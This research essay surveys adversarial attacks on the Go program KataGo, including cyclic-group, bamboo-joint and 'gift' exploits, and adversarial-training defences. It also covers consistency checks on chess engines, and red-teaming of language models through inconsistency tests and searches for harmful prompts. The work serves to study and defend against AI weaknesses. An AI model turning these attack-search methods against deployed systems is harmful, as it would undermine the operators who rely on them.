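Researchers cannot easily predict how much an adversary will improve with a given amount of training. The bamboo-joint adversary improved steadily and then stalled, and more training might have produced a sudden jump like the original adversary's or nothing at all. The starting point also matters. The researchers once began training an adversary from the 2022 network itself, which was a far stronger Go player than any of the adversaries. After 50 million steps it had made no progress against a frozen copy of that network, although other runs were clearly improving by that point.

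### Whether enough attacks would close the gap

One conclusion the results support is that attackers have a lasting advantage. A defender has to handle every kind of ring, while an attacker needs only one that the network misjudges, and attackers have always found one. Wu similarly argues in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that a network can learn to handle most cyclic positions and still fail on some particular combination of features.

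In this interview, Wu explains the error in terms of eyes. Players learn to judge an eye by its four diagonal points: if the opponent holds two or more of them, the eye is usually false and will not keep the group alive. The rule fails on rings such as the two-headed dragon. This surprises people too, but they usually understand it after a few examples, whereas the network seems to need many examples covering the variations.

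The other conclusion is that training against a large enough collection of attacks would work. Tseng and colleagues think this is possible because defending against a known attack takes so little compute. Each defence in the nine rounds took about 31 GPU-days on average, and the victim programs kept their earlier defences. The researchers were limited by the compute needed to find new attacks.

Some evidence suggests that what the victims learned carries over to unfamiliar attacks. Although none of the nine rounds included the cyclic adversary that beat the December 2023 network, the victims got steadily better at defending against it over the first four rounds, and it won only about 5 per cent of its games against the final victim. Attacks also seem to have become harder to find. In training, the first two adversaries progressed to victims with 1,024 visits, while those in rounds five to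 eight never got past 64.

Both pieces of evidence have weaknesses. The victims stopped improving against the unfamiliar adversary after the fourth round, although they kept training against new attacks. Rounds five to eight may look difficult only because some adversaries got stuck in training.

The evidence suggests that training against varied attacks gives partial protection, but nine attacks are too few to show whether more would remove the remaining weakness. All nine descended from the same adversary, so the victims may have seen less variety than nine unrelated attacks would have provided. The plateau after round four makes it doubtful that more rounds of the same kind would be enough.

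Researchers could test this by continuing the rounds and, after each one, training several new adversaries from different starting points until they won, say, half of their games at 4,096 visits. If the computing needed for attack kept rising faster than the computing needed for defence, a large collection of attacks would be a plausible solution. If the computing needed for attack levelled off, the network would need to learn about rings in some other way. A smaller board would save computing, though Tseng and colleagues recommend at least 13 by 13. Some of their attacks did not work on smaller boards, and the bamboo-joint attack needed 15 by 15.

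### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has changed a great deal since these tests. The May 2024 network was the last and strongest of its size, and KataGo began releasing a larger type that same month. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger type because getting their adversary-training program to run it would have taken extra software work. Nobody seems to have published an adversary trained against any KataGo network newer than May 2024.

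By July 2026, KataGo had collected more than 95 million games from volunteers, and its latest network had trained on about 5.9 billion positions, compared with 4.3 billion for the May 2024 network. If the developers have kept including cyclic positions at a similar rate, the latest network has had more than twice as much training on them as the May 2024 network. In April 2026, the project adopted a much larger network that an outside contributor had trained with support from the company ZhiziGo.

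A late-summer 2026 notice on KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* lists version 1.18.1 as the latest release, and version 1.18.2 was in use by September. AI Sensei, an online service that analyses Go games, announced in *Transformers are here* that KataGo's new transformer networks will give stronger analysis with "fewer misreads in complicated fights" at about the same speed. Better reading of fights might include better reading of rings, but the announcement includes no test of this, and the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built lost to cyclic attacks.

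KataGo's own ratings also don't show whether the weakness remains. They come from about 2 million games between KataGo networks, and the project warns on its site that they may be slightly inflated because the networks play only each other. The project includes a variety of networks to limit non-transitivity, but because none of the opponents are adversaries, a network could gain hundreds of points without getting better at defending a cyclic group. The site's update log from January 2022 to April 2026 describes new designs, optimisers and speed improvements but does not mention cyclic groups.

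The most recent published assessment from a KataGo developer is an interview with Wu that Go Magic posted in March 2026. Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges "the vast majority" of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong, but that the research problem is "still unsolved" because nobody knows how to make a network reliable on such positions. The article adapts a podcast that may be older, since the host says the original attack came out a year or two earlier, so Wu's statement may not cover the networks of 2026.

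Wu once trained KataGo for a week on a single famous problem, number 120 in an eighteenth-century Japanese collection. The problem contains a string of more than a dozen stones in atari that the opponent can't safely capture yet. An ordinary Go program misjudges this position badly, but after about half a week of special training KataGo was finding new moves that Wu had not seen in human analysis. This worked because all of the training went into one position, whereas a defence against rings would have to cover an enormous number of positions.

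### Defences that nobody has tried on Go

Tseng and colleagues suggest several alternatives, some of which would use less computation to produce attacks for a defender to train on. In latent adversarial training, for instance, the attack changes the values inside the network directly, so nobody has to find a sequence of moves that causes a failure. The network learns to answer correctly despite these changes. This could expose it to many more kinds of error for the same amount of computation, but the changes may not correspond to anything that can happen on a Go board.

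One proposal is to replace ordinary self-play with policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that trains a growing population of players. At each step it trains a new player to beat a mixture of the existing ones, adds it to the population and works out a new mixture. A player that specialises in capturing rings could stay in the population even if it is weak against most opponents, and the others would have to learn to deal with it. Iterated adversarial training resembles a small version of this, since the victim's training data kept the games against all earlier adversaries. A full version would also train against varied opponents that had not all descended from one attack.

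Another possible defense is the training method behind DeepNash, a program that learned the board game Stratego, which has far more possible lines of play than Go. The method aims to approach a Nash equilibrium, and a player at equilibrium would not lose to a cyclic attack. But a large network only approximates the equilibrium, and rings could be so rare in its training games that the approximation is poor in positions that contain them. Nobody has shown that the method can match KataGo's ordinary strength in Go.

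A defender could also keep training the victim during the attack. This suits a Go server with thousands of games, because its operators could notice that one opponent keeps winning in the same way and train on those games. It would help less for someone who runs a downloaded copy of KataGo at home, because an attacker can download the same network and practise in private before playing the owner.

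## Which errors this kind of search can locate and which it misses

New adversaries beat each repaired version of KataGo. Those wins do not show how many other weaknesses the program has, because training an adversary reveals only some kinds of error, usually one at a time.

### What the search responds to

An adversary learns from whether it wins or loses, so a mistake by KataGo affects the training only if it changes who wins. Wang and colleagues recorded the average margin but did not train for it. Suppose KataGo regularly wastes two points in a certain corner position. If the adversary trails by 100 points, the waste does not change the result, so training does not push the adversary to steer games there. Even the best programs are well short of perfect play and often make mistakes like this. Finding them takes a stronger player or a much longer search of each position.

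The adversary must also be able to cause the error often when it plays. An error that came up in one game in 100,000 would appear about ten times in a million games, probably too rarely for a small network to learn which of its moves led there. Rings of stones in danger of capture are rare in ordinary games too, but the adversary learned to create one in almost every game.

Some errors occur only in positions that an opponent could not bring about alone. The attack by Lan, Zhang and colleagues added extra moves to a position, and two were enough to make KataGo play badly at fewer than 50 visits. But the move history then implied that KataGo had just chosen a poor move. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

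An adversary's win does not always reveal an error. On 7 by 7 and 8 by 8 boards, Tseng and colleagues found that their adversaries won some games as Black by playing ordinary Go. The komi on those boards favours Black so heavily that Black wins every game when KataGo plays itself, so KataGo's losses as White there are not evidence of a blind spot.

### One run, one exploit

Once a training run has found a winning plan, further training mostly refines it. Tseng and colleagues describe the training as highly path-dependent, meaning the result depends on the starting point, the order of opponents and chance.

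Two of their adversaries attacked the same network, the final victim of the nine rounds, and each kept features of the version it started from. The bamboo-joint adversary started from an early version of the original adversary, which tended to surround large groups with stones in atari, and it did the same. The adversary that opens by passing started from the finished original, and maps of where its rings formed look much like the original's. But an adversary can also change strategy during training. The last adversary of the nine rounds first settled on an inside group with two kos, then switched to the small diamond.

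An adversary that learns a new exploit can also get worse at using an old one. After Wang and colleagues retrained the original adversary against the May 2023 network, its win rate against the 2022 network fell from 97 to 56 per cent.

The starting point may also affect whether an attack works against deep search. None of the six adversaries below trained against victims with more than about 1,000 visits, yet three of them beat victims that searched much more deeply.

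| Adversary | Started from | Faced several versions of its victim after that | Total GPU-days | Win rate against deep search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed inside shape | Adversary that beat the May 2023 network | Yes | 4,476 | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| Larger ring | Adversary that beat the May 2023 network | No | 3,671 | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Last of the nine rounds | Finished original | Yes | 7,337 | 42% at 65,536 visits |
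| Passes at the start | Finished original | No | 2,434 | 5% at 4,096 visits |
| Gift | Early version of the original | No | 1,865 | Drops sharply above about 1,000 visits |
| Bamboo joints | Early version of the original | No | 1,401 | 4% at 4,096 visits |

Tseng and colleagues suggest that three of the adversaries may have succeeded because they trained for longer, or because they started from an adversary that could already beat a strong, deep-searching victim. The amount of training separates the successes from the failures in all six runs. It can't be the whole explanation, because the original adversary needed only 2,223 GPU-days to win 72 per cent of its games against the 2022 network at 10 million visits, although that network had no protection. The starting point fits every case except the adversary that opens by passing. Six runs that differ in several ways at once are too few to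 distinguish these explanations.

An unsuccessful search is therefore weak evidence that a program is sound. A successful search can also miss other errors, as the one that found the ring missed the gift error.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* described two possibilities in 2023. KataGo might almost have the right concepts, with one or two faults that more training could remove, or it might have "a huge field of miscalibrations", with a new exploit to find after every repair. The results up to May 2024 look more like the second, but nearly all the exploits that worked reliably involved rings of stones, which suggests many faults of one kind.

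That inference is weaker because most of the later adversaries descended from one that already captured rings. Only two runs started before the adversary had settled on rings. One found the gift, and the other found rings held together by bamboo joints. Many more runs from unrelated starting points would show whether rings dominate because KataGo's other errors are rare or because the searches began near ring captures.

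### What people found by playing and by hand

People found several errors of Go programs without training anything. The best known is that programs misjudged ladders, even with thousands of playouts. A ladder has almost no branches, since each side has only one sensible move at a time, but it can run for dozens of moves, and its outcome may depend on a stone on the far side of the board. People also found that programs miscounted the liberties of very large groups and made errors in the flying dagger opening. KataGo's developers dealt with these three problems one at a time, and Wang and colleagues note that such repairs work only for flaws that someone already knows about and can describe.

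In mirror Go, one player copies the other's moves on the opposite side of the board. Programs rarely train against this strategy, but over a long game an ordinary good move is likely to break the symmetry, so the strategy wins only occasionally.

Ordinary play can also expose an error that nobody was looking for. In the fourth game of their 2016 match, AlphaGo had not predicted Lee Sedol's move 78. It then made a mistake and lost its only game of the five.

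All these errors arise in positions that people reach in normal games or with very simple tricks. No real game would produce the position that Michael Dennis built by hand, which KataGo loses 40 per cent of the time when it plays the winning side. Wang and colleagues conjecture that Black's simple plan is hard for KataGo because it takes many moves and allows no mistakes. If Black had to answer ten threats and missed each one 5 per cent of the time, it would fail in 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40 per cent of games. An adversary could not find this error because it could not lead KataGo into the position, but a person could find it by thinking of a task that is easy to understand and allows no mistakes.

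### Checks for inconsistent evaluations

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed a way to find errors without an opponent or a stronger judge. People often cannot tell whether a strong program's evaluation is right, but they can tell when two of its evaluations contradict each other. The method uses inputs that are related in a way that constrains their correct answers. If the program's answers violate that constraint, at least one of them is wrong.

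They applied four such checks to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine far stronger than any human that, like KataGo, looks ahead with tree search. Its evaluations run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and each check compares two evaluations that should be practically equal. For most of the tests, the engine examined 400 positions per evaluation.

| Change to the chess position | Positions tested | Evaluations differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.5 |
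|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or mirror a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play the engine's own recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides' pieces | 400,000 | 0.4% | Less than 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare but severe. In one position from a master-level game, the engine estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 per cent and recommended a rook move. After that move, it estimated Black's chance at zero, because White could force checkmate.

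Fluri and colleagues then replaced random sampling of pawnless boards with a genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered positions to increase the contradictions. With 1,600 positions per evaluation, gaps above 0.75 appeared on 0.08 to 0.2 per cent of boards over three runs, compared with 0.01 per cent in random sampling. Gaps above 0.05 fell from 15 to about 9 per cent of boards. The directed search found more of the worst errors but fewer of the small ones, much as an adversary does in Go.

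Extra search helps more here than it did against the rings. When Leela Chess Zero examined eight times as many positions, its failures fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) summarises similar work on Stockfish, another chess engine. One team found inconsistencies of every kind it tested on more than 40,000 positions. A second team reproduced them with the same shallow search, but found Stockfish much more consistent when it searched deeper. It reported that, for each position, the inconsistencies disappeared beyond some depth. In Go, by contrast, KataGo still chose the losing move in all five of the finished adversary's traps after 1 billion visits.

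These checks would probably have missed the ring error. If a network misjudges a ring the same way however the board is turned, its answers are consistent but wrong. The check on recommended moves is more likely to find the error, because KataGo's estimate drops sharply shortly before the capture. But the sample would need to contain a ring in danger, and fewer than one ordinary game in a thousand does. Wu and Wang's team used edited pairs of positions, with the ring intact on one board and broken on the other. These pairs are a kind of consistency check, and KataGo failed them badly, but people thought of breaking the ring only after they learned from the adversary's games that rings mattered.

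### Searches for illegal moves and for variety

An adversarial search can use a set of rules instead of the final score to identify errors. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) studies networks that learn chess only from written lists of moves, as a language model learns from text. The adversary plays White and makes only legal moves, and it succeeds when the network replies with an illegal one, so no expert has to judge the result.

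The most effective adversary ran the network on each of its legal moves and played the one after which the network gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. Against a network trained on 10 million random games, this caused an error in 97 per cent of attempts, compared with 67 per cent for random legal moves. When White played the legal moves the network rated most probable, an error followed in only 17 per cent. All 24 networks had errors. They were small, so these results are weak evidence about strong players, but the gap between 17 and 97 per cent shows that ordinary play can leave many errors undetected.

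None of these searches is designed to return a varied collection of errors, but MADRID, described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024), is. Samvelyan tested it on TiZero, a program that plays a football video game. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball and stores a separate starting situation for each combination of cell and reference player. It repeatedly alters a stored situation and estimates how much worse TiZero does there than the reference player. If the new situation gives a larger gap, it replaces the old one. A strong exploit in one cell therefore can't replace a weaker one in another, so MADRID produces a map of errors across the pitch, including situations in which TiZero misplays the offside rule.

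MADRID's results are closer to a list of errors than anything the Go searches produced, but they depend on which features people choose in advance to divide the cells. Dividing them by ball position would not help find an error that depends on something else. MADRID can also place the players anywhere, so some of its situations may be hard for an opponent to reach. Applying the idea to Go would require features such as the size of the largest ring, which nobody would have thought to include before 2022.

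### What a person could correct if told when

Tseng and colleagues define a standard that describes the ring error well. A program is human-robust in a given setting if an all-knowing observer could never get a substantially better result by asking a person of ordinary skill to take over some decisions. The improvement counts only if the person achieves it consistently and intentionally, without hindsight.

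The condition "consistently" rules out lucky guesses, since a coin flip would sometimes choose the right move. "Intentionally" rules out good moves made for bad reasons. Some beginners hurry to capture stones that are already dead, which wastes moves but happens to stop an adversary from using those stones later. They would lose this protection as they improved. The small early KataGo network seems to have survived some of the adversary's early traps in much the same way.

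For Go, a substantially better result means a win instead of a loss. A stricter standard would also count a gain of, say, five points. None of the programs that Tseng and colleagues tested meets even the weaker standard, because an amateur could defend against the attacks virtually every time. Against the cyclic attacks shown in their paper, the amateur only has to capture the inside group, which has few liberties, before the attacker captures the ring. A person can stop the gift and bamboo-joint attacks just as easily.

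The definition separates knowing what to do from knowing when to do it. An amateur watching KataGo would disagree with many of its moves and be wrong nearly every time, so stepping in at every disagreement would make the program weaker. The observer picks the few moments when the amateur is right. A simple warning can partly replace the observer, but only for an error that someone has already found. For example, the amateur can be told to count a large group's liberties when it closes into a loop.

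Nobody can actually play the part of an all-knowing observer, so no number of failed attacks would show that a program is human-robust. A trained adversary and an expert who can find the decisive move afterwards are enough to show that it isn't.

Tseng and colleagues consider only opponents that someone could train with a reasonable amount of computation and gray-box access. Without this kind of limit, no program could qualify. They give the example of an opponent that is far stronger than the program but resigns as soon as it detects a human. Against that opponent, handing over to a person would always help.

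### Whether KataGo is superhuman

Wang and colleagues call KataGo superhuman. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* disputes this, arguing that strong human players can beat the strongest programs. It says that after AlphaGo's victory in 2016, everyone had agreed that human dominance of Go was over.

The first objections were to the original title, *Go has been un-solved*. Game theorists call a game solved when they have worked out its result under perfect play, which nobody has done for full-size Go. The author had used the word loosely, to mean that someone had built a program that beats everyone, and changed the title. The author also suggested that people should talk about Go more like the video game StarCraft than like chess. Another commenter objected that the attack might concern "one particular AI having issues", but withdrew the objection after Tony Wang pointed to the wins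 over Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from using one word for two quantities. In the notation used earlier, where W(μ, π) is the share of games that opponent μ wins against player π:

average strength of π = average of 1 − W(μ, π) over the opponents π usually meets

worst-case strength of π = lowest value of 1 − W(μ, π) over all possible opponents

Worst-case strength equals ½ minus the exploitability. With 4,096 visits, the 2022 network's average strength against human professionals was probably close to 1, while its worst-case strength was at most 0.03. KataGo's ratings measure average strength, but the post's title is about something closer to worst-case strength.

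*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports a similar result in another game, the card game Legends of Code and Magic, where programs were closely matched against each other but 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them. That figure comes from one training run per program, so some of the gap may be due to chance differences between runs.

The post's case is stronger than a pure worst-case argument because people learned the attack, so the opponents a program might usually meet came to include some who could beat it. The KataGo program that Kellin Pelrine beat on KGS can reasonably be called superhuman only against people who do not know the method. The December 2023 network is harder to classify, since Pelrine beat it only after repeated attempts. Anyone who calls a program superhuman should therefore specify which opponents they mean.

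### How far the case extends beyond Go

Go suits this kind of search unusually well. Every finished game has an undisputed winner. Wang and colleagues could play a million games, each taking a few minutes of computing, and could query a fixed copy of the victim program at any point. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be hard to exploit, so success would suggest that many other systems were vulnerable. They also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

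Other experiments make that second possibility less likely. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one on a two-player game, in which researchers froze programs trained by several methods and trained an exploiter against each. Every exploiter eventually won more than half of its games. Programs trained against a population of opponents, including by PSRO, were generally harder to exploit than one that had trained alone, but still far from an equilibrium. Unlike KataGo, the frozen programs were not superhuman at a game people have studied for centuries, so this result supports the method more than the claim about strong systems. Closer to KataGo's level, the exploiter that Timbers and colleagues trained for Go beat their copy of AlphaZero in 90 per cent of games without search and 65 per cent at 800 visits.

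None of the chess tests described above trained a weak opponent to beat a top engine over whole games. They show that superhuman engines evaluate some positions badly, which is necessary for such an exploit but not sufficient.

In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), the attacker can remove some of the victim's available moves in small poker games and other environments. Choosing which moves to remove did 2.2 times as much damage as removing them at random in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. This shows that programs trained by self-play can depend heavily on a few options, but an opponent in Go can't remove legal moves.

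In very small games, unlike in Go, it is possible to prove that no exploit remains. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses linear programming to compute the exact best reply to a player, and averages the gain from it over the players. An average of zero proves that the players are at a Nash equilibrium, where no such gain is possible. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many for this calculation.

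Outside games, an attacker may not have a copy of the model to query. The owners of commercial language models usually let people send questions but not inspect the internal probabilities, which the best attack of Balogh and Jelasity needs. Consistency checks need only the model's answers. Hu and colleagues asked six language models from 2025 to evaluate chess positions without pawns and the same positions rotated by 180 degrees. At most 10.6 per cent of the 500 pairs received evaluations within three pawns of each other, and the models often declared the rotated position illegal. Because these models were poor judges of chess, the result shows that such checks work through a public interface, but not that they expose flaws in a stronger player.

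Errors are harder to find in tasks without a score. Nobody can replay a future event a million times, and a forecast may take years to settle. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both now long out of date, for probabilities that have to obey simple rules. For example, the chance that an event happens and the chance that it doesn't must add up to one. GPT-4 broke this rule by more than 0.2 on 10.9 per cent of questions, and its errors on a more complicated rule linking conditional probabilities exceeded the same threshold on 58.8 per cent.

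Prompting GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite cut the first figure to 2.9 per cent. But its answers to reworded versions of the same question became less consistent, with the share of large gaps rising from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent. Similarly, the rule against early passing in KataGo stopped one exploit but made another possible, based on seki.

Legal judgments have no agreed correct answer, even in hindsight. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to make bail decisions for 1,560 real suspects and for altered versions of them with better or worse criminal records. In 78 cases, it denied bail to the original suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record. In a separate test, they reworded one fact in each of a set of human-rights cases. Rewording a random fact rarely changed a legal model's prediction, but rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily flipped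 half of its "no violation" predictions. As in Go, the errors were much easier to find with access to the system's internal workings.

When a system gives two contradictory answers, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which, and a system that makes the same mistake every time produces no contradiction. Rainbow Teaming, Samvelyan's search for harmful prompts to language models, avoids these problems by using another model to compare the answers that different prompts produce. The search then depends on that judge, and may collect prompts that the judge wrongly rates as harmful while missing failures it can't detect. A search in Go doesn't need such a judge, because the rules decide whether the ring has been captured.
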